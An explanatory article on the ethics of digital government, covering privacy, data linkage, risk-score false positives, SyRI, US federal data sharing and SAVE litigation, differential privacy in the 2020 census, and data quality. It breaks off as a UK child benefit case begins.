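# Ethical concerns in digital government: privacy, data quality, transparency and accountability when public bodies use big data, blockchain and AI

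## Digital government and the list of ethical concerns

Digital government is the use of digital data and software by public bodies to make policy, take decisions and deliver services. Examples include a tax authority filling in people's returns from data it already holds and a ministry sorting ten thousand consultation replies by computer. Many writers treat the term as a synonym for the older word "e-government". The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies) distinguished the two in a 2014 recommendation, which defines e-government as using the internet and related technology as a tool for better government, and digital government as making such technology an integrated part of how a government modernises itself. Roughly, an office practising e-government puts its paper form on a website, while one practising digital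 government may drop the form because other offices already hold the answers. Much of the ethical trouble starts when offices reuse data in this way.

Most countries now have some form of digital government. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the United Nations survey of November 2026 put 151 of 194 countries in its "high" or "very high" groups, up from 138 in 2024. About 1.95 billion people live in countries below the global average. The UN scores countries on their online services, telecommunications and human capital, but doesn't count wrong decisions, so a country could rise in the ranking while its benefits software falsely accused people of fraud.

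### Deciding cases and informing policy

Public bodies use the technology in two ways that raise rather different problems.

Public bodies use software to decide individual cases, such as whether an applicant gets a benefit or a tax return should be audited. Software that makes such a decision about a person, or substantially shapes it, is an automated decision system. Sweden's public employment service has one called BÄR, which the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* describes among 200 government uses of AI. BÄR analyses a jobseeker's profile to predict their chances of finding work, and the prediction guides what training and support the service offers.

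They also use it to inform policy, the general rules and programmes under which officials decide individual cases. This is part of evidence-based policymaking, which means choosing and revising policies according to systematic evidence of what works, not custom or opinion alone. The evidence might be a forecast, an evaluation of an earlier programme, or a summary of responses to a public consultation. Germany's Federal Statistical Office, for instance, is exploring whether AI can find the passages in a draft law that will cost businesses money to comply with, and predict how much. Several countries have used Polis, an open-source platform that clusters thousands of opinions and identifies the statements on which people agree.

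The difference matters because errors in individual decisions are easier to identify and challenge than errors in forecasts. A wrong decision in a case affects a particular person. Whether the agency made a mistake is usually a factual question (it overpaid her or it didn't), she can appeal if she learns what happened, and an auditor can in principle count the mistakes. A bad forecast affects everyone a little. Nobody is notified, and showing that it led to a worse policy requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

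Governments have adopted AI much faster in routine administration and services than in policymaking. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 member countries, excluding Germany and the United States, which did not take part. Of these, 31 used AI in internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 used it to support policymaking and 12 for oversight, such as spotting irregular contracts. The share using it for policymaking rose only from 33% to 36% in two years. The OECD's explanation is that sorting documents is a structured task, while policy work involves more contestable judgements and needs data that are harder to get.

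That explanation is plausible, but the figures probably understate the use of AI. They are counts of countries, so they don't measure how many decisions involve AI. In the same survey, 15 countries reported using generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. An official who reads such a summary before making a decision is using AI to inform policy, however the ministry answered the survey. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, adds that adoption is often informal and limited to individual tasks. It also warns of "shadow AI", tools that staff adopt faster than anyone writes rules for them.

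The two uses also influence each other. An agency that flags suspicious claims will eventually report how many it flagged, and a minister may treat that number as a measure of fraud and change the law in response.

### The technologies

Big data usually refers to datasets with three properties, which *Transforming Government by Leveraging Disruptive Technologies* (Wimmer, Viale Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lists as the three Vs: volume (there is a lot of data), velocity (it arrives fast) and variety (it comes in many forms). The European Union's DATACROS project, for example, searches records of more than 70 million companies in 44 countries for ownership structures that may hide corruption or money laundering. In government, the variety often comes from data linkage, which joins records about the same person or firm from different databases.

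Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples, while older rules-based software follows a long series of "if this, then that" statements that somebody wrote out. In the Canadian province of Alberta, a machine learning system uses historical fire, weather and ecological data to forecast where wildfires are likely, so that crews can be in place beforehand. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* notes that some people don't consider rules-based software to be AI. That label makes little difference to someone whose benefit has stopped, and both kinds of software are automated decision systems if they shape a decision.

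A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and can summarise, classify and write. France's Albert helps civil servants search regulations and draft replies to citizens' questions, and a human agent checks each reply before it goes out.

A blockchain is a shared record whose entries are linked by digital fingerprints, so that later changes can be detected. Georgia's property registry has used one to secure land titles.

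### Risk scores, false positives and base rates

A public body looking for fraud, error or need among a large number of people rarely has the staff to check everyone, so it ranks them. A model gives each person or application a number, called a risk score, and officials check those above a cut-off. A false positive is a person whom a check or model wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of the population that has the feature officials are looking for, such as an overpayment.

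These three ideas interact in a way that surprises people. In an invented example, an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 2% are overpayments. Its model catches 90% of the overpayments, or 1,800 of 2,000, and wrongly flags only 5% of the 98,000 correct claims, or 4,900. Of the 6,700 people who get a letter as a result, 73% were paid the correct amount.

Now give the same model a population in which 20% of claims are overpayments. It flags 18,000 people rightly and 4,000 wrongly, and the share of mistaken letters drops to 18%. Nothing about the model has changed. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the model catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

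$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

and when *b* is small, the innocent people in the second term of the denominator easily outnumber the rest. (The 5% and the 73% are both candidates for the phrase "false positive rate". Statisticians mean the 5%. The person with the letter cares about the 73%.)

Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the problem. Lowering it catches more overpayments but bothers more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly flagged claimants to accept for each overpayment recovered. That number should depend on what follows a flag, since a phone call is a nuisance but a suspended payment can mean missed rent. Measures of fairness also conflict over how false positives should be distributed across groups.

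Agencies often publish how many cases a system flagged but not how many of those flags proved correct. Brazil's Alice system, which looks for fraud, errors and waste in public purchasing, analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases. The OECD reports the value of the contracts concerned, equivalent to 4.15 billion euros, and a fall in processing time per audit from 400 days to 8. It does not report how many audits found a real fault, and without that number nobody can tell whether Alice flags the right purchases.

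### Mason's four issues

These concerns are much older than the use of machine learning in government. In 1986, Richard Mason, who taught management information sciences, grouped them in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age* under privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. Privacy covers what people must reveal about themselves and what they may keep back. Accuracy covers who is responsible for information being right and how someone harmed by an error can be compensated. Property covers who owns information and the channels that carry it, and at what price it should change hands. Accessibility covers what information a person or organisation has a right to obtain. The four issues are still known by their initials, PAPA.

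Mason's privacy argument was mainly about data linkage. He reasoned that a person may let one institution hold fact A about them and another hold fact B without consenting to anyone holding both together. His cases came largely from government. In one, Massachusetts welfare officials sent tapes of recipients' Social Security numbers to some 117 banks to look for accounts above the permitted limit. The first pass flagged about 1,600 potential violators, but Mason did not report how many were false positives.

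Florida's legislature suspected that strict building codes made taxpayers pay for facilities that hardly anyone used. For one of the resulting studies, monitors stood in the bathrooms of Tallahassee Community College and recorded the use of toilets, mirrors and sinks every 15 seconds. Officials defended the study as valuable for policymaking. The American Civil Liberties Union got it stopped, but only after the state had its data. The people observed had good reason to object, even though none of them lost a benefit or faced an accusation.

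On accuracy, Mason cited studies of the National Crime Information Center, a database that American police consulted nearly 400,000 times a day. Over 4% of its stolen-vehicle entries were wrong, as were 6% of its warrant entries and perhaps half of the criminal history records that local agencies supplied. He also described a crewman who drowned in 1980 after his fishing boat sailed into a hurricane-like storm off New England. The boat sailed into the storm because one weather buoy was out of service and the government forecast had put the storm several miles off its true path.

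Mason's concerns about property and accessibility have held up less consistently. His main example of property was the expert system, a program that holds the knowledge of skilled workers, and he asked how those workers should be paid for it. That question is relevant again. He also worried that databases costing thousands of dollars would replace cheap print in public libraries. That worry now seems dated, but some people still lack the equipment or training to take part.

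Mason's essay is an argument from striking cases rather than a survey. He warned that one case, in which Chicago programmers matched city files and found well-paid employees with unpaid parking fines, had probably been exaggerated in retelling. Even so, the essay was influential. In *Revisiting Mason*, Freeman and Peace (2005) credited it with guiding the field of information ethics for almost 20 years, but wondered whether its four issues had become dated.

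### Ten concerns

By 2019 the technologies had changed, and Alexander Ronzhyn and Maria Wimmer, researchers on digital government at the University of Koblenz-Landau in Germany, reviewed what other authors had written about the ethics of using the new ones in government. They presented *Literature Review of Ethical Concerns in the Use of Disruptive Technologies in Government 3.0* in Athens in February 2019, and it appears in IARIA's *The Thirteenth International Conference on Digital Society and eGovernments* (2019). "Government 3.0" is a label for the stage at which public bodies rely heavily on technologies such as AI, big data and blockchain, both to tailor services and to base decisions on data. Ten headings cover the ethical concerns that such a government raises:

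1. Privacy: what a public body may learn about people, and what else it may do with the data.
2. Data quality: whether the records about a person are right.
3. Quality of evidence: whether the findings behind a policy hold up, which they may not even when every record is right.
4. Transparency: what outsiders can find out about a system and its decisions.
5. Accountability: who answers for harm and has to repair it.
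6. Inclusivity: whether some people cannot use a service, or lose by the way it works.
7. Value alignment: whether the aims built into a system fit the values of the people it serves.
8. Information ownership: who controls the data and the records.
9. Cost: what a system takes to build and run, and who pays.
10. Trust: whether people are willing to rely on the system and the body behind it.

Mason's four concerns all appear in the list, though some have been split. His accuracy questions covered both whether a record is right and who answers when it is wrong, which are now data quality and accountability. Accessibility has been divided into transparency and inclusivity. Value alignment has no real equivalent in his list because the computers he described mostly stored and matched records, whereas someone who trains a model has to choose what it should predict, and that choice builds in an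 aim.

The technologies work differently, so one would expect them to raise different concerns from the list. Linking large databases threatens privacy, for the reason Mason gives, and data quality, because an error in one file spreads to the next. Machine learning raises both concerns and can also reduce transparency. The OECD points out that the complexity of deep neural networks, a common kind of machine learning model, can make it difficult to understand how they produce a given output. This also weakens accountability, because an official who cannot explain a decision will struggle to defend or correct it.

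A literature review can show which concerns authors discuss, which helps in checking a list for obvious gaps, but it cannot establish how often harm occurs. Academic attention follows funding, fashion and recent scandals, so a concern discussed in forty articles may affect few people, while a less interesting one, such as cost, may arise in nearly every project. Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of decisions and a count of the bad ones, and a literature review provides neither. Ronzhyn and Wimmer's review also came out more than three years before ChatGPT made large language models familiar in offices. In the list above, a fluent but false summary generated by such a model for a minister belongs under "quality of evidence".

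Lists of government systems have a similar limit. The OECD concluded that all 200 uses of AI in its sample could pose at least one type of risk if badly designed or used. This does not show how often harm occurs, and the OECD cautioned that the sample does not represent government AI in general. Better numbers are scarce because few governments collect them. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2026 figures reported measuring the impact of their AI systems in any way. The best evidence on most of the ten concerns therefore comes from documented cases, in which a court, an auditor or a journalist went through the records, although these cases over-represent disasters.

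Loss of trust is better treated as a result of the other nine concerns than as a separate harm. A false record or a secret rule can hurt someone directly, whereas distrust is mostly what people feel once they have heard about such things. Distrust can then add to these problems, since people who distrust an agency may withhold information from it or avoid claiming what they are owed. But a government that tried to raise trust for its own sake could do so with good publicity for a bad system, and the people relying on that system would be worse off for trusting it.

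## Privacy and the reuse of personal data

Writers on privacy use the word in at least three different senses, and whether a particular use of government data counts as a violation often depends on which sense is meant. One example is the use of the home address that a worker has to put on her tax return.

Suppose a tax office passes on a worker's address. On the simplest view, privacy is secrecy, and a fact stops being private once other people know it. The worker's neighbours, her employer and the postal service already know her address, so the tax office does not violate her privacy by sharing it. Others treat privacy as control. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, defined it in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Under this definition, the worker has grounds to object when the tax office shares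 her address. But she never chose to give the tax office her address either, so compulsory tax returns would also violate her privacy, and few people think they do.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an alternative in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which a person gave it. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence or under a legal duty. Changing any of these can breach the norm. The worker can properly give her address to a tax office that needs it to assess her and must keep it confidential. If the tax office then gives the same address to immigration police, both the receiver and the terms have changed. This account fits Mason's worry about joining fact A to fact B well,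 because each fact was harmless in the setting where the person gave it.

Norms can be bad, or may not exist yet. Nissenbaum therefore adds a second step, which is to ask, after finding a breach of a norm, whether the new flow of data serves the purposes of the setting and people's wider interests better than the old one did. Someone who wants stricter immigration enforcement will answer that differently from someone who wants everybody to file a tax return, so the theory identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. It is also poorly suited to slow change, because an agency that shares addresses for ten years may turn sharing into the norm.

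### Purpose limitation and consent

Purpose limitation is the legal rule closest to contextual integrity. Under it, a body that collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires bodies to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Research and official statistics count as compatible, and a legislature can authorise other uses within limits.

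The United States has a similar rule. In the 1960s officials proposed a national data centre that would merge agencies' files, probably by Social Security number. The proposal led to a public outcry, hearings and eventually the Privacy Act of 1974. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Under the Act, an agency may share a record without the person's consent only in listed circumstances. One is a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that wants to use its records in a new way must publish a notice and take comments for at least 30 days. People also have some rights to see and correct the records an agency holds about them. Since 1988, Congress has also required agencies to have a written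 agreement before they match each other's records by computer.

Data need such a rule more than most things a government owns. The OECD's *The role of data in building trust* calls data "non-rivalrous", meaning that several people can copy and use them at once, including for new purposes. Unlike a school building, a school register can be put to a second use, such as an immigration register, while the school is still using it and without anyone there noticing.

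Purpose limitation also has drawbacks. If it is applied strictly, a widow has to report the same death to six offices. The protection it gives also depends heavily on how officials word the purpose. "Preventing the misuse of public funds" rules out very few uses of the data, far fewer than "administering housing benefit" does.

Asking people's permission for each new use of their data does little to solve this problem when they cannot refuse. A welfare claimant, unlike a shopper who dislikes a supermarket's loyalty card, cannot go elsewhere. For this reason, the GDPR's preamble advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and gives public authorities as the main example. The US Privacy Act protects refusal in one respect by barring agencies, with some exceptions, from denying a person a right or benefit for declining to disclose a Social Security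 number. Consent is also impractical for detecting fraud, because people committing it would refuse. Public bodies therefore usually rely on a law that permits the processing, and the limits in that law have to protect people in place of the ability to refuse.

### How linkage identifies people

Officials often promise that they have removed the names from a dataset, but this can offer little protection. Latanya Sweeney showed this in the 1990s, when she was a graduate student at MIT. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers hospital records without names or addresses, but with each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for 20 dollars, and it held the same three items next to each voter's name. Six voters shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three were men,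 and only one lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his hospital record.

The arithmetic explains why three dull facts are enough. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code with 25,000 residents, spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{24{,}999}\approx 0.65$$

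Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that date of birth, sex and ZIP code probably singled out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle, a computer scientist, repeated the exercise in 2006 with the 2000 census and got 63%.

Identifying Weld also took some luck. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, pointed out in 2012 that many Cambridge residents were not on the voter list, so another man with the same three details could have been missing from it. Newspapers had covered Weld's collapse and hospital visit, which made the match easier to confirm. Most people get less publicity, but a government that links two datasets doesn't need such luck, because it usually has names, addresses and identity numbers in both.

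Linking datasets can also produce information that nobody supplied. In 2005 Dutch authorities began a project called Waterproof, which used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Benefit rates depend on whether a claimant lives alone. If a claimant's home uses almost no water, she may live somewhere else, perhaps with a partner, even though she never told the water company about her relationships and it recorded only her water use. The inference can be wrong, for example when she is in hospital.

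### SyRI

The Dutch data protection authority criticised Waterproof, and the data linking moved to a more secure environment that officials called the "black box". This system eventually became SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which got its own legal basis in 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is the most detailed public account.

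A group of public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, would ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, health insurance status and whether a person had to take integration courses.

A government foundation collected the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and kept a separate key. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator earned points, with more for rarer circumstances, and a total above a preset cut-off counted as a potential hit. The government's examples of suspicious signs included a bank balance that grew enormously in a year, and several lock-up garages combined with several newly registered vehicles. The foundation decoded the hits and sent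 them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided which people deserved investigation.

Each of those people became the subject of a "risk report", which could stay on a register for two years. Police and prosecutors could obtain reports on request. Nobody had to tell the people in the reports, although they could ask. If the analysts cleared someone, the officials had to destroy that person's data within four weeks.

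Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to its aim.

The court accepted more of the government's case than the result suggests. It agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, citing undisputed figures of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion in welfare fraud. It also thought the state should use new technology for this. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to show beforehand that the tool was effective. This is a weak point in the reasoning, because a judge who weighs an intrusion against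 a benefit would ideally know how large the benefit is.

The government lost because the safeguards were inadequate. The risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret, and even the court could not see how officials had validated the model. People could hardly defend themselves against a report they didn't know about, and those SyRI cleared could not check that officials had handled their data properly. The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out bias. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the model would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background, though it did not find that this had happened.

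The court's other objection concerned purpose limitation and data minimisation, the rule that a body should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. The judges accepted that the stated purpose was specific enough, but they found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories left out. Each participating body judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent reviewer looked at the combined set before the minister approved it. The combined set is the right thing to examine, because Mason objected to combining files rather than to any single file.

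The judgment removed the legal basis for SyRI, and the government did not appeal. The court left in place the separate provision under which the same bodies exchange data to fight fraud, and it did not order the state to publish the risk models or destroy the data. Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, found that Dutch supervision and enforcement bodies still relied on profiling, under broad legal powers and with little dedicated case law, even after scandals such as the tax authority's unlawful use of nationality data in childcare benefits.

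### The consolidation of US federal databases

SyRI joined files for one project at a time. President Donald Trump's order of 20 March 2025 was broader. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it required agency heads to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate them. It also demanded access to data from every state programme that receives federal money. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that impeded this sharing.

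The government's stated reason was to reduce waste, fraud and abuse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between 233 and 521 billion dollars a year to fraud. Linking records can recover some of this money. When the Treasury gained access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered more than 31 million dollars of improper payments in five months. But that pilot predated the order, and it compared payments with one list, for one purpose, under a law that Congress had passed for it. Its success therefore supports narrow matching more than general consolidation.

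POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, objected that the order goes against good data security practice and helps deportation at the expense of privacy. Every extra copy of the data, and every extra person with access to it, creates another chance of theft or careless handling. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, had copied the agency's main file on more than 300 million people to a cloud environment without independent oversight. The agency replied that it knew of no breach.

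Tax records illustrate the dispute over using personal data for a new purpose. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reported that in July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it. Congress restricted the sharing of tax information after the Watergate scandal, but the restriction has exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an earlier appeals ruling that the law probably allows the IRS to disclose an address when it receives a complete request.

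ICE's requests were incomplete. ICE had to supply the taxpayer's address, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. On 8 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the block on the practice. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without individually checking that each request met the law's conditions.

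Voter checks have produced the largest dispute. Since 1986 a system called SAVE has let officials check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Officials used to look up one person at a time, normally by immigration number, and SAVE did not include most citizens born in the United States. In May 2025, after a separate executive order on elections, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches. A state can now upload its voter list, and SAVE sends the names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which returns its matches to DHS with the full number and a citizenship code. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states ran tens of millions of voter records through SAVE.

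In this case, reusing the data creates errors. The Social Security Administration collected citizenship information to run benefits, and people who naturalise don't have to update it until they request a new card or claim a benefit. The file can therefore be good enough for paying pensions but still list a citizen as a foreigner. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026).

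Sooknanan struck down the expanded system on 22 June 2026. She found that it violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rules and the Privacy Act's sharing limits and notice requirements. DHS had launched the system without the required notice, and its internal documents described the system as not in compliance. NOTUS's *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database* reports that a federal judge in Florida, meanwhile, ordered the government to restore the expanded features for four states. On 25 September the Supreme Court put Sooknanan's ruling on hold, by a vote of 6–3 according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

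The U.S. Supreme Court's order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) relies on a provision of a 1996 immigration law. Despite any other law, the provision bars government bodies and officials from restricting the sending of information about citizenship or immigration status to DHS. The majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have authorised DHS to receive this information, since otherwise officials would have to break either the 1996 law or the privacy laws. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the provision binds officials and agencies, whereas the restriction here comes from another Act of Congress. The majority called that distinction illusory. On its reading, Congress made a large exception to the Privacy Act in 1996 for information about citizenship and immigration status. The order is provisional. It is based on a prediction about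 who will win, and it lets the government use SAVE while the appeal continues.

NPR notes that the order also opens the way for DHS to use SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in every state. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), a campaign group and a plaintiff in the SAVE case, sued over those lists in August. It alleges that agencies plan to disclose the details of hundreds of millions of Americans to state election officials through an online portal.

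Other transfers have had mixed results in court. The Blaze's *Supreme Court hands DOGE and Trump two big victories* reports another 6–3 decision, which let DOGE see Social Security records. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, reports that a New York court ruled in October 2026 that the government's personnel office had broken the law by giving DOGE millions of federal employees' records, but has yet to decide the remedy. The government has fared better with welfare data. Moore (2026), in *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*, reported that in September a judge refused several states' request to stop DHS from obtaining it. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that nonprofits in a separate case failed to show that sharing aid recipients' details would cause irreparable harm.

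Courts have mostly decided narrow questions, such as whether a particular statute covers a particular transfer and whether the people suing can show harm before a trial. They have seldom decided whether merging government files is acceptable, so these outcomes can look inconsistent. Harm is hard to show when it consists of an agency knowing something about a person. The receiving agency may also have its copy of the data before a court acts, as with the 47,289 tax records.

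### Differential privacy and the 2020 census

People can also learn personal details by linking published government statistics with other information. For example, if an office reports that 12 people on a street receive a disability benefit, then reports 13 the month after one new neighbour arrives, other residents can infer that the neighbour probably receives it, even though no name was published.

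Differential privacy is a mathematical reply to this problem, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and a colleague set out in 2006. The idea is to add random noise so that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, *M* the randomised procedure that produces the statistics, and *S* any set of possible outputs. Then *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

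$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so including a person's data can make any result at most about 65% more likely. A snoop who started out 50% sure that someone was in the data could become at most about 62% sure. Unlike removing names, this guarantee holds whatever other data the snoop has, now or in the future.

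Adding or removing one person changes a simple count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is 1/ε. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, so the count is off by an average of 2 people in either direction, and about one time in twenty it is off by more than 6. On a block with 12 residents, an error of 2 is 17% of the population and an error of 6 is 50%. In a town of 12,000, the same errors are 0.017% and 0.05%.

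The guarantee of differential privacy weakens with each table published about the same people. If an agency publishes ten counts and wants a total ε of 0.5, it can give each count only 0.05, which raises the scale of the noise to 20 and would make the count for the small block useless. Someone therefore has to choose which statistics to keep accurate, much as someone has to choose the cut-off for a risk score. Differential privacy also does not help against SyRI or SAVE, where the agency wants to single out individuals.

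The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census because of what it found when it tried to re-identify people from its 2010 tables. It had protected the 2010 data mainly by swapping some households between areas. Bureau researchers reconstructed individual records from the published tables, linked these to commercial data, and reported correctly re-identifying 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, replied in *The role of chance in the Census Bureau database reconstruction experiment* (2022) that the experiment had no control group. They said most of its matches would be expected by chance, since guessing that someone is white, for example, is usually right on a block where nearly everyone is white.

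John Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues responded in 2023 by examining people for whom such guessing fails. They found that an attacker could use the 2010 tables to infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. This answers the main point of the criticism, because people who stand out locally also have the most reason to worry about being identified.

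For the 2020 redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau kept state populations exact and added noise to the population counts below that level. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the totals agreed. Because counts can't be negative, any error in the count for an empty block makes it too high. Michael Wines of the *New York Times* found that the census listed 14 residents in a Chicago block that consisted entirely of a bend in the Chicago River. The census also listed two residents in Monowi, Nebraska, a village known for having only one.

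Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki, Cory McCartan and colleagues made a more serious criticism in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). They tested the Bureau's trial data and found that it systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts. They also warned that mapmakers could not reliably use it to draw districts of equal population. The Bureau responded partly by reducing the noise, raising ε from 12.2 in the trial to 19.61 in the published data. It told users to combine blocks so that errors cancel out. It also pointed out that swapping had caused errors, which users never saw because the Bureau kept the details secret.

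Later evidence mostly supports the Bureau on accuracy. When Kenny and other members of the same team compared the two methods in 2024, they found that the final data were about as accurate as swapped data. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other census errors, though they could be substantial in small places. The census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents in 2020, which is a much bigger problem for most towns than the noise. But this accuracy required weaker privacy protection. With ε at 19.61, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Defenders reply that this is the worst case across all the redistricting tables together, and that a realistic attacker would learn far less. They may well be right, but their argument relies on assumptions about likely attackers, which the formal guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

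The method has since become a political issue in planning for the 2030 census. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, to investigate the method's use in the 2020 census. If the Bureau dropped it, it still could not publish exact figures for every block, because federal law forbids it to release data that identify a person. It would need to use swapping, suppression of small counts or some other distortion, and show that the replacement can withstand the attack that defeated the privacy protections in the 2010 tables.

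## Data quality: when the records about a person are wrong

The Social Security file behind SAVE was good enough for paying pensions but not for checking voters, so its quality depends on what it is used for. Richard Wang and Diane Strong surveyed people who work with data, and their paper *Beyond Accuracy* (1996) defines high-quality data as data that are fit for use by the people who need them.

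Suppose an agency has a wage report from a woman's employer and wants to know whether she worked in the second week of May while she was drawing unemployment benefit. Accuracy means that the recorded value is true, so the report is inaccurate if the employer typed $5,600 instead of $6,500. Completeness means that the agency has all the records it needs, including those from any other employer. Timeliness means that a record is recent enough, so an address she left last year is out of date. Validity means that a field measures what the decision needs. If the report gives her pay for April to June as one total, that total can be exactly right and still not show whether she worked that week.

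(Data managers often use "validity" more narrowly, to mean that an entry has the permitted format. The made-up five-digit ZIP codes that the IRS accepted from ICE were valid in that sense.)

Poor validity is hard to spot because the record itself is accurate. Correcting typing errors or buying a better database doesn't help. South Africa's checks on grant applicants, for instance, counted money arriving in a bank account as income, although it could be a loan from a relative.

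### Small error rates in large populations

In the invented example, 2% of claims were incorrect and the agency's model wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones. The agency sent 73% of its letters to people who owed nothing. At the same rates, an agency that pays a million people would wrongly flag 49,000 of them because their files contain an old address, a namesake's wages or some other defect.

The table gives the share of flagged people who owe nothing under other assumptions, for a data match that catches 90% of overpayments.

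| Recipients who get too much | 5% of the rest wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 52% | 18% |
| 2% | 73% | 35% | 10% |
| 10% | 33% | 9% | 2% |

An agency can also work backwards from the result it wants. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of overpayments caught and *p* the share of flags that should be right, then the share *f* of correctly paid people whom the match wrongly flags must satisfy

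$$f\le\frac{sb(1-p)}{p(1-b)}$$

With a base rate of 2%, *f* must be below about 1.8% for at least half the flags to be right, and below about 0.2% for nine in ten to be right. The American police files that Mason described had errors in 4% to 6% of their vehicle and warrant entries. Not every error produces a false flag, but that many errors would make it hard to keep *f* below these limits.

### The child benefit suspensions

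HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find people who had moved away, HMRC asked the Home office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The most detailed account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

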